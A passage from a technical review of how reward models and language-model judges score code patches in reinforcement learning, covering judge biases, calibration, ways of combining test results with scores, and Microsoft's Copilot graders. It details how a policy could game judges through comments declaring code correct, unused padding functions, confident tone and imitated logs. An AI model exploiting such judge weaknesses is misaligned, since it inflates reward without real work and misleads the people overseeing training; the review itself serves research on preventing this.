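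Paul and colleagues ran two further tests that are closer to a reward model's task in training. For each contest problem in the first test, the reward models ranked 40 solutions written by several language models, and the researchers measured how well the top ten captured the fully correct ones. In the second, the reward models compared correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to mislead a judge. The last two columns give the results for Python.

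| Reward model | Correctness accuracy, ordinary pairs | Top-ten hit rate | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 29.3 | 54.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 91.4 | 57.7 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 96.3 | 74.5 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 97.4 | 83.0 |

The first three models are almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but they differ greatly in ranking and in resistance to misleading code. Athene, the best existing model on the main benchmark, did worst on both. Models can be compared fairly within a column, but the columns use different programs, so the drop from one column to the next doesn't measure harm.

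Results also vary between benchmarks. AceCodeRM-7B chose the correct program in 82% of the *Themis* correctness pairs but in 46% of the *CodeJudgeBench* repair pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A model's accuracy on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on a policy's patches.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

A policy cannot exploit some biases, and the clearest example is bias from the order in which answers are presented. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever came second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested judges against developers' preferences and found that taking order into account lowered accuracy by 8 to 24 points for general-purpose models and by 10 to 45 points for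 models fine-tuned as judges.

These effects are large, but the policy doesn't control the order of the patches. If developers shuffle the patches, the bias becomes random error. They can reduce this error by having each pair judged in both orders and dropping the pairs where the verdicts disagree. A reward model scores each patch separately, so it has no order effect of its own, although inconsistent verdicts in its training data still make it less accurate.

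#### Comments, names and length

Features of the code itself mislead judges more. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect contest programs in five languages, removed their comments, and asked six language models whether each program was correct. They then changed the programs' appearance without changing their behaviour. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the Python programs.

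| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment suggesting a novice author | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Comments describing a different task | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| Long, random variable names | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| Eight functions that are never used | 89.3% | 53.4% |

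In the main experiment, which added only one unused function, a comment declaring the code correct raised acceptance more than any other change. It influenced every judge. On wrong Python programs, it raised the acceptance rate from 37% to 49% for GPT-4o, from 19% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 17% to 42% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. A policy trained on such verdicts would earn reward for asserting that its patch works. Half of the Python programs tested are correct, so adding the comment to every program would raise Gemini's overall acceptance rate from 58% to 68%. A reward curve would show this as a ten-point improvement, although no additional program worked.

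However, Gemini distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones almost as well with the comment as without it. Its acceptance rate was 43 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones without the comment, and 40 points higher with it. A policy that learned to always write the comment would therefore still receive more reward for correct code. This is close to the case that Kwa and colleagues analysed, in which the error in the reward is nearly independent of quality and wastes some of the optimisation without reversing it.

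Unused functions do more damage. Adding eight of them shrank the gap to 36 points and made the programs five to six times as long. This would reward the policy for padding its patches, against Repairity's criterion that a repair should change only what it must. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges, so the reward for padding might not appear until patches were very long. The preference for long variable names would reward code that people find harder to read. This preference appeared in 80% of the cases that Moon and colleagues tested, and even random two-letter names did better than the original ones.

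Comments that described a different task made judges reject correct programs. With GPT-4o and Java programs, acceptance of correct code fell by 27 points. Judges seem to use comments as evidence of what the code does, so a policy would probably learn to restate the issue in its comments. Such comments would help hide the fault in a bad patch, though they would be harmless in a good one.

Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict reduced some of these effects but left most in place, and it lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered Python programs from 72% to 67%. Removing the comments is simpler and seems to reduce accuracy less. When Jiang and colleagues removed them, the average accuracy of 12 judges on newly written programs fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. Accuracy was 71.4% when the judges saw the model's whole response, including any explanation. Developers could therefore hide all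 comments and explanations from the judge and lose about two points of accuracy. This would stop the policy from earning reward through the claims it makes in them, but variable names and unused code could still influence the judge, and the judge could no longer assess the quality of the comments.

#### Stated confidence

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the *CodeJudgeBench* pairs with the answers unchanged, but added a note to the judge's prompt that described the two answers differently. For example, one note described the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct repair 67% of the time when it came first and 49% when it came second. With this note, it did so 93% and 13% of the time, so its choices mostly followed the note.

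The same note affected Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger general model, less. It raised the model's accuracy from 74% to 84% when the confident answer was correct and lowered it from 80% to 74% when that answer was wrong. A GPT model also improved from 83% to 92% when the confident answer was correct, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it with the answers reversed, so the result doesn't show how often confidence would mislead it. If a judge reacts to a confident tone as these models reacted to a description of one, the policy is rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it has reason to be.

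A note that called the first answer long and detailed made all three judges less likely to choose it. This seems to conflict with the finding that unused functions raise acceptance. The most likely explanation is that a judge can penalize an answer described as long and still treat a long program as thorough. Developers therefore can't assume that a length bias favors longer answers or shorter ones, and telling a judge to ignore length may not remove the bias.

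#### Preference for the judge's own family

It is difficult to measure whether a judge favours its own family's code, because a strong model may prefer its own answers for being better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgements of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality statistically and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These results aren't specific to code.

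On code, models' preference for their own solutions seems to come mainly from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku compared its own solutions to short Python problems with DeepSeek's, without being told who wrote them. It chose its own 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. When only one of the two solutions had a written description of the function, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Claude's extra preference for its own code disappeared when the researchers normalised the code to remove such surface differences. DeepSeek, whose own code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

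Zhao and colleagues found that telling a judge that one repair came from its own model family had little effect on its accuracy on repair pairs. Accuracy changed by less than one point for the GPT model and Qwen3-4B, and by at most three points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

A policy trained on these preferences would be rewarded for documenting and formatting code as the judge does, even if another company had built the judge. Repairity may have encouraged this twice, because Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on Claude's solutions and then rewarded it according to Claude's preferences. Adding a second judge from another family might not correct the bias if that judge favours the same style, as Gemini and DeepSeek did in the comparison with Claude Haiku.

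### A judge checked against human experts

*CCrepairBench*, the C++ study, measured how well its judge agreed with people. Five experts sorted 100 repairs into the judge's four categories: genuine fixes, trivial deletions, excessive modifications and invalid fixes. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's repairs that the judge finds with how often it is right when it names that category. The judge scored 0.602, compared with 0.592 for the experts' agreement with one another and the study's estimate of 0.25 for random guessing.

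They concluded that the judge was as reliable as an expert. But they compared the judge with the experts' most common answer, and each expert with the other experts individually. This favours the judge, because a group's most common answer is usually less noisy than one person's and so easier to agree with. The experts also often disagreed, which limits how precise any reward based on these categories can be.

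In training, a repair earned 0.5 if the judge called it a genuine fix and another 0.5 if it also compiled. A repair that the judge rejected earned nothing, even if it compiled. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this training raised the share of repairs that compiled from 63.9% to 81.9% and the share of genuine fixes from 49.9% to 70.8%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's repairs reached only 75.2% and 62.1%.

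When the researchers removed the judge from the reward, the policy learned to delete the faulty code, so 97.0% of the repairs compiled but only 0.9% were genuine fixes. Evidently, a judge that agrees only moderately with experts can still prevent an exploit this blatant.

The same kind of judge that provided the reward also counted the genuine fixes, so the 21-point gain wasn't measured independently. The compiler also contributed to the reward. Gains were small on benchmarks that weren't part of the reward, from 54.9% to 56.9% on HumanEval and from 63.8% to 64.8% on MBPP. According to the paper's appendix, "the trained model" wrote the repairs that the experts classified, but the stage of training isn't specified. If it was the final policy, the researchers checked the judge on patches it had rewarded, which few others have done. An expert count of genuine fixes before and after training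 would have provided an independent measure of the gain.

### Why accuracy on a fixed set overstates reliability in training

Pairwise benchmarks contain one right answer for every wrong one, but on a hard issue a policy writes mostly wrong patches. A larger share of the patches a judge accepts are then wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. The *RePaCA* model, for example, accepts about 80% of correct patches and 14% of overfitting ones. The share of its accepted patches that are wrong is 15% if half of the patches that pass the tests are correct, and 62% if only one in ten is.

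Suppose that during training the policy writes eight overfitting patches for one issue. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that it accepts at least one, and the algorithm then makes that patch more likely. The effect of a random error will fade. But if the patch has a feature that consistently leads the judge to accept wrong patches, the policy will write more patches like it, and the share of wrong patches that the judge accepts will rise from 14% towards 100%. The judge's accuracy on the original test set will stay the same, because neither the judge nor the test set has changed.

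The policy's real progress also makes judging harder. As it learns to solve the easier issues, it writes a mix of right and wrong patches only for the harder ones, and the remaining faults are less obvious. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect could be. Twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on pairs of programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a better judge and probably a better programmer. Each set included only problems that the model writing the programs had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so Gemini's problems were probably harder.

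Checks of accepted patches therefore have to be repeated as the policy changes, and small samples give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If experts review 100 accepted patches and find 15 wrong, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish 15% from 62%, but not to detect a rise from 15% to 20%.

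## Patch reward models trained on test results

When a project has working tests, developers can check thousands of patches automatically instead of asking experts to read 100. They can also train a reward model to predict the test results. Like Repairity's reward model, it scores patches without running them, but its training labels don't depend on a language model's opinion of each patch. If reinforcement learning then goes wrong, developers can rule out a language-model judge as the cause and examine the reward model and the tests.

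### What a test label records

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes the usual rule for deciding whether a patch works. Each issue has fail-to-pass tests, which reproduce the bug and should pass once a patch fixes it, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch scores 1 if it passes all of these tests and 0 otherwise.

Unlike pairwise verdicts, labels from test results can record that every patch for an issue is wrong. A persuasive comment has no effect on a test result, although the reward model may still learn to favour such comments by accident. However, Django's Patch A and Patch B get the same label, whereas a judge could prefer the tidier one.

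The reward model in *SWE-World* (2026) takes both the patch and the test code as input. It writes a simulated test report before predicting whether the patch passes or fails.

### Why good selection doesn't guarantee a good reward

Shum and colleagues found that best-of-n selection, the easiest way to try out a reward model, can give badly misleading results. Their model, SWE-RM, reads the full log of an agent's work on an issue, followed by the patch, and judges whether the agent resolved the issue by answering YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

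Two early versions, verifiers A and B, gave similar gains when used to select among an agent's attempts. A raised the share of issues solved by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. When used to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, A produced steady improvement, while training on B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Selecting a patch by its score depends only on which patch scores highest. Suppose two working patches for an issue score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failing patches score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Selection picks the working patch that scored 0.9. If the other working patch scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, selection would pick the same patch, but reinforcement learning would discourage that other working patch more than any of the failing ones.

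The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) detects this kind of error. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has six pairs of a working and a failing patch. The first set of scores orders five correctly, for an AUC of 0.83, and the second orders three correctly, for an AUC of 0.5. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, so B misordered roughly one more pair in ten.

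Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 work. Shum and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the scores into ten bins and averaged the gap between each bin's average score and its share of working patches, weighting each bin by its number of patches. Suppose 60 patches score about 0.9 and 36 of them work, while 40 score about 0.2 and 8 work. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. Verifier B's error was about three times verifier A's.

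Calibration can worsen while the other measures barely change. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on data with different ratios of working to failing attempts. They tested each one on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a coding model that solves 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt.

| Working to failing attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
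| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The calibration error more than quadruples between the first row and the last, while selection gets worse by less than two points.

It is less clear that poor calibration caused the collapse. Verifiers A and B were both trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several agents and collections of issues, at a ratio of 2:1, while B's came from one outside model and one collection, at 1:4. The verifiers therefore differed in AUC, calibration and probably much else. Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that a calibrated reward model changes the policy, on average, just as the true results would, but this can't be right in general. If 30% of patches work, a model that scores every patch at 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, yet the policy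 can't learn anything from it.

The training algorithm also makes some calibration errors harmless. Shum and colleagues used GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) rather than PPO. GSPO samples several attempts at each issue, 16 in their runs, and calculates each attempt's advantage from the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When the score is the whole reward, halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave every advantage unchanged. Only distortions that change the relative spacing of scores for the same issue can harm training. The AUC has a related weakness. Shum and colleagues calculated it over all 16,000 attempts at 500 issues together, so a model could raise its AUC by recognising easy issues, which does not help in GSPO. An AUC calculated within each issue would be a better guide.

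### Scores, tests or both as the reward

The final SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 attempts in roughly 170 projects. Choosing among 32 attempts, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could do worse as the number of candidates grew. This is over-optimisation on real patches, measured independently by tests, and it appeared at a KL divergence of no more than 2.5. Shum and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar attempts, since one wrong patch with a very high score is enough to spoil a selection.

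The SWE-RM paper compares different rewards for reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters. Adding SWE-RM's score to the test result gave 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With SWE-RM's score alone, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off lower, probably because some of the scores were wrong. The combined reward's lead over tests alone is 15 issues out of 500. The difference between two independent samples of that size would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the lead isn't convincing by itself. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

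| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The model in the last row, which is separate from verifiers A and B, was trained on only 5,000 attempts. It was about as good at selection as SWE-RM but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. A policy trained on its scores solved between a third and a half fewer tasks than one trained on tests alone. Training on SWE-RM's scores alone worked about as well as training on tests, so a reward model can replace tests without much loss, but a weak one makes the policy much worse. None of these runs used a KL penalty. One might have slowed or prevented verifier B's collapse, but Shum and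 colleagues didn't test this.

A model trained to predict test results can add information beyond the tests themselves. Its scores differ among attempts that all pass or all fail, where the tests alone give GSPO no learning signal. It has also learned from many projects, so it may give a low score to a patch that passes one project's weak tests but resembles patches that failed stricter tests elsewhere.

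A comparison on short programs gives a more mixed picture. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AceCoder*, had GPT-4o mini write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 programming problems. They then had a stronger model solve each problem and discarded every test that its solution failed. The resulting labels are closer to AI judgements than most test results are, because the tests enforce any misreading of a problem that the two models share. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of programs with clearly different pass rates. They then trained three starting models with REINFORCE++, a PPO-like algorithm without a value function. The table shows average scores over nine benchmark results.

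| Starting model | Before training | Reward model's score as reward | Tests as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The two rewards work about equally well for the first two models, but tests work clearly better for the third, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. With the reward model, the third model's score rose from 61.6% to 83.5% on HumanEval but fell from 45.8% to 41.9% on the completion version of BigCodeBench and from 28.7% to 25.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. The average does not show these losses. With tests as the reward, the model improved on BigCodeBench and stayed level on LiveCodeBench.

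Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, although they don't show any examples of it. The problem may instead be that the reward model was trained only on programs by the fine-tuned Coder model, and the base model writes different ones. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also writes different programs, and it did slightly better with the reward model than with tests.

The *AceCoder* reward model was more useful for selection than for training. Using it to choose the best of 64 programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised that model's average by 2.6 points, while training the same model on the reward model's scores raised it by 0.1.

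### How much the reward model should read

Reward models trained on test results can differ in what information they receive. SWE-RM reads a log of everything the agent did, including the output of any tests the agent ran itself. These logs can be so long that a reward model with a 32,000-token context could score only one attempt in eight, compared with 99.5% of attempts at 128,000 tokens. The extra information is useful, but the policy writes much of the log and might learn to make it look like the log of a successful attempt.

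BoostAPR's main reward model takes only the patch as input, not the issue the patch is meant to resolve. This worked best in Li and colleagues' tests, where the policy solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a patch-only reward model, 39.4% when the reward model was also given the issue, and 38.9% when it was given the full context. They suspect that the other versions learned to recognise easy issues instead of good patches. A patch reveals a good deal about the bug because it contains the lines it removes and some of the code around them. But without the issue, a reward model can learn little more than what working patches tend to look like.

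BoostAPR is the closest counterpart to Repairity that uses labels from tests, since it also trains a reward model on patches and then runs PPO. The fine-tuned policy wrote four patches for each issue in SWE-Gym, a collection of issues with working test environments. Li and colleagues ran every patch and calculated a label that gave credit for applying cleanly and for the share of tests passed, then subtracted a penalty for the patch's size. The reward model learned both to predict this label and to rank pairs of patches with the Bradley–Terry loss. Predicting the label gives the rewards a fixed scale, which pairwise comparisons don't provide. The policy reached 40.7% with both objectives, 39.2% with prediction alone and 38.8% with ranking alone.

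A second reward model divides each patch's score among its edited lines, so that PPO gets a reward for each line instead of one number for the whole patch. Its labels come mostly from stack traces, the lists of function calls that led to an error. If a test fails and the trace includes an edited function, the labels attribute the failure to the edits in that function.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
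|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| After PPO with whole-patch scores | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| After PPO with scores divided among lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

PPO with whole-patch scores added 14.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the result varied by about 0.3 points across three training runs. The evidence for the second reward model is weaker. One run with it solved 30 new issues but failed on 18 that had been solved before. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, but the standard two-sided McNemar test on those counts gives about 0.08. The larger gain on Defects4J is more persuasive because its bugs are in Java, which the training data didn't include.

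Li and colleagues also compared training with selection, a comparison Repairity lacks. Choosing among the fine-tuned model's patches by their whole-patch scores gave 26.1%, only 2.7 points more than a single attempt. Here training was far more effective than selection, the reverse of the *AceCoder* result.

However, much of the gain from PPO may have little to do with whether the reward identifies working patches. When Li and colleagues rewarded the policy for sharing wording with the official fix, it still reached 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that the policy learned to write valid patches. The evaluation counted a patch as a failure if it didn't apply cleanly, and BoostAPR's reward deducted up to 1.5 points for malformed patches. Any run with such a deduction would teach the policy to avoid them. On Defects4J, by contrast, the wording reward gave 13.8%, below the fine-tuned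 model, while the reward model trained on test results gave 19.2%. Test labels therefore seem to matter most when the policy has to apply what it learned to unfamiliar projects.

The BoostAPR policy improved until about step 250, then levelled off and had not declined by step 300. Li and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.1. If that is an average per token, as is common, a 300-token patch could have a total divergence of about 30. The run shows that PPO can optimise a patch reward model for a while without visible harm, but it was too short to show what would happen with more training.

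#### Judging patches in groups

In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced R4P, a reward model that reads an issue and four patches together, reasons about them, and lists the patches it judges correct. They designed it to judge absolute correctness, so it can reject all four. Comparing patches still helps. If only one patch handles a missing dictionary key, the difference draws attention to a case that a judge might overlook when reading either patch alone. Without special training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B classified 55.9% of patches correctly when it read them one at a time and 61.9% when it read them in groups, partly because it approved bad patches less often in groups.

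Xu and colleagues trained R4P with GRPO on patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for SWE-Gym issues. R4P judged the patches in groups, and its reward was the share of each group it classified correctly. It was then tested on 1,340 patches by four other agents. About half of these patches were correct, and R4P classified 72.2% of the 1,340 correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored 71.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge in Repairity, 68.1%. R4P classified all four patches correctly in 41.8% of groups, compared with 34.6% for Gemini.

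Xu and colleagues then used R4P as the only reward for an agent built on Qwen3-32B. Within 300 steps, the agent solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, ten points more than before training, and its success on tests rose along with the reward. A reward that was wrong about more than a quarter of patches still improved the agent, which counts against treating the 81% accuracy from *Checking the Checkers* as a general minimum for judges. They didn't train the same agent on test results, so it is unknown how much R4P's errors limited the improvement.

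R4P returned the same verdict in all 32 repeated runs for 88.8% of patches. Xu and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, and it does reduce noise, but it also makes R4P's mistakes easier to exploit. Judging patches in groups of four won't help much if all four share the same fault, which becomes more likely as training makes the policy's patches more alike.

### Combining test results with a model's score

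If tests are available during training, developers must decide how much the reward model's score may add to the test result. Suppose the policy writes three patches for an issue. The first works but is clumsy, and the reward model scores it 0.3. The second fails the tests but reads well, and scores 0.9. The third is plainly wrong and scores 0.1. The table shows their rewards under four rules, where the test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

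| Patch | Test result + score | Test result + 2 × score | Score added only after a pass | Small adjustment for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but working | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |

When the score is given double weight, the failing patch with the higher score gets a larger total reward than the working one. A failing patch gets the larger reward whenever its lead in score, multiplied by the weight on the score, is greater than 1. Shum and colleagues use a weight of 1 and scores from 0 to 1, so a failing patch can at best tie with a passing one.

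Preserving that order doesn't prevent the problem, though. Under the first rule, the persuasive patch gets a reward of 0.9, above the three patches' average of 0.77, so GRPO or GSPO makes it more likely. This happens even though a working patch in the same group gets a higher reward. On test results alone, the persuasive patch would get 0, below the average of 0.33, and either algorithm would make it less likely.

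In *ReCode*, whose method was first called Posterior-GRPO, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed something similar on programming problems. Their reward model scores the reasoning a policy writes before its program. It was trained on samples of reasoning that a language model had deliberately improved or damaged, so its labels are AI feedback. When they simply added this score to the test result, the score rose to almost 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's performance stagnated. As with SWE-RM, a failing program could at best tie with a passing one.

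Their solution was gating, which grants the reward model's score only if the program passes every test. The score then rose slowly, and performance improved with it. Over several benchmarks, the policy averaged 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for training on tests and correct formatting alone. A softer gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed, did worse than the strict one. The reward model picked the better reasoning in only 63% of 219 hand-checked pairs. Gating made even this weak model useful, because the policy got no reward from its score unless it solved the problem.

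Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common in research on software tasks. They advise developers to treat correctness as a condition that no other score can offset, and to report how sensitive their results are to the weights.

However, gating doesn't help on hard issues where every patch fails. For these, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in the table's last column. The policy acts as its own judge and compares pairs of failed attempts at the same issue, using the official fix as a reference. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into reward adjustments of at most 0.15 in either direction. Every passing attempt earns more than every failing one as long as the largest adjustments for passing and failing attempts add up to less than 1.

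With this rule, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 32.1% with tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. The gains are small, and repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about a point, but random adjustments of the same size didn't reproduce them. This is some of the more direct evidence that AI judgements can improve training on real software issues when tests still determine which attempts succeed.

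The limit of 0.15 does little to limit the judge's influence on the policy when every attempt fails. The judge's preferences are then the only difference between the rewards, and GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so adjustments of 0.15 affect the policy as much as adjustments of 1.5 would. Wu and colleagues also describe an alternative that keeps the effect small, which is to subtract the average of the other attempts without dividing.

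Fan and colleagues use the model's score only for passing programs, whereas Wu and colleagues got their best results by adjusting rewards only for failing attempts. Both findings can be right. Wu and colleagues' judge was given the official fix and compared attempts at the same issue, which makes it harder to exploit than a reward model that scores each piece of reasoning on its own. They also measured success by tests, which would show little benefit from teaching the policy to prefer the neater of two working patches.

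### Where tests fall short as a standard

Many software changes come without tests. Xu and colleagues examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 11,854 Python projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub. Of about 365,000 that met their quality criteria, only 28% included tests. A reward model trained on test results therefore learns from an unusual minority of changes, probably the more carefully maintained ones. Its scores are extrapolations when developers use it where no tests exist, which is where they need it most.

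Running the tests is also slow and sometimes unreliable. On Xu and colleagues' machines, testing an official fix took 50 seconds on average, while R4P took less than a second per patch. During their agent's training, testing reached the 30-minute limit on 29 of 49 validation issues. Some of the patches probably contained endless loops, but a time limit can also fail a sound patch if the project's test suite is very large.

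Overly strict tests can reject valid patches. To limit this, Shum and colleagues removed issues that no attempt had solved, since such tests are a common reason that every attempt fails. The filter is sensible, but it must also remove some issues that were only hard.

Narrow tests cause the opposite error, as with the Django fix that broke named tuples. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied dataset to average out mistakes in the labels. This should work for mistakes that vary from project to project, for the same reason that a judge's random errors do little harm, but not for faults that tests rarely check for in any project, because patches with those faults get the same label as sound ones. A policy trained directly on narrow tests can also learn to exploit their gaps, and a reward model trained on the results of those tests may pass on the same weakness.

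Maintainers might also reject a patch that passes every test, for example because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or rewrites far more code than it needs to. BoostAPR's deduction for large patches addresses a small part of this problem. None of the SWE-RM, BoostAPR or R4P papers reports asking maintainers whether they would accept the trained policy's patches.

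This matters more for these models than for Repairity, because test results provided both their labels and their final scores. If a policy learned to write patches that pass tests but that no maintainer would want, its benchmark score would still rise. Tests are a more independent check on a policy trained on AI judgements.

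## What developers report from training on graded patches

Companies that sell coding tools can test a policy and also measure whether programmers keep the code it suggests. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this with the model that suggests edits in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, after training it on a language model's grades.

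### How Microsoft turned grades into a reward

As a programmer types, the Copilot model uses the open file, recent edits and cursor position to predict the next change. It outputs one or more small patches, but it can also output nothing, because even a correct edit is a nuisance when unwanted. Half-written code rarely passes a project's tests, so a language-model judge is a natural source of reward.

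Each training example has a reference answer, and the reward is always 1 or 0. If the reference contains an edit and the policy suggests one, the judge grades the suggestion from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the reward is 1 if the grade is at least 0.8. The judge treats the reference as an example of a good answer, so the policy doesn't have to match it. If the policy suggests nothing when the reference contains an edit, the judge grades that choice, and a grade of 0.5 is enough. Fixed rules can set the reward to 0 whatever the grade, for example if the patch is malformed or stops the file from compiling. The rules can give a reward of 1 only when the reference is to change nothing, in which case suggesting nothing gets 1 and any edit gets 0.

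With this threshold, a patch graded 1.0 gets the same reward as one graded 0.8, so the reward doesn't push the policy to keep optimizing its patches for the judge once they pass. But a wrong patch also gets the full reward if the judge grades it 0.8.

The training algorithm is REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO. The policy writes eight responses to each task and, as in GSPO, each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group's. Tasks that the policy almost always passes or fails don't count towards the update. The minimum pass rate is between 20% and 50%, depending on the kind of task, so a task with only one approved response never counts. This probably protects the policy from some of the judge's mistakes, because a lone approval is more likely than most to be wrong.

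Copilot's policy learned from a live judge, unlike Repairity's, and Gong and colleagues do not describe a trained reward model or a KL penalty. Without a reward model, there is none to go out of date, but the policy is directly exposed to the judge's consistent errors and training requires many grades. The two stages of reinforcement learning behind the first released model lasted 2,690 steps in total, with 512 responses per step, or about 1.4 million responses.

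### Correcting the judge

Gong and colleagues checked the judge against programmers' behaviour. They ran it on recorded editing situations, sorted by whether the outcome was an accepted suggestion from an earlier model, a rejected one, or no edit. They counted its false negatives (good suggestions it failed) and false positives (bad suggestions it passed). An AI agent then read samples of the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts and rewrote the judge's instructions. They repeated this for 24 rounds, until the error rates stopped changing much.

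After Gong and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions, its false negatives fell by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%. Most of the improvement was in the less dangerous kind of error, because only false positives reward bad patches. They measured both changes on the situations they had used to rewrite the instructions, so the judge may have improved less on new ones. The labels are also noisy, since a programmer may dismiss a correct edit because it came at a bad moment.

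The policy kept inserting correct code a line or more from where it belonged, despite training examples aimed at this error. For example, it would put a password field before the email field instead of after it. The judge already had 14 criteria, and Gong and colleagues suspected that adding another would make it worse at applying the rest, so they added a second judge that looks only for misplaced insertions. If the second judge finds one, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the main judge's verdict determines the reward. They call this arrangement *grader boosting*.

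During the training stage that introduced the second judge, the share of responses that passed its check rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. The second judge may not account for all of this modest gain, because the researchers also repeated the 355 corrected examples of this error five times in the training data.

They later added another specialised judge to reject incomplete suggestions, such as a function's first line without its body, and examples of longer completions. The average inserted text grew from 38 to 59 characters per patch, but rejecting incomplete suggestions evidently wasn't enough to make programmers keep more code. With five of the later candidates, programmers still kept significantly fewer characters than with the system then in use.

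### The patch-count bonus

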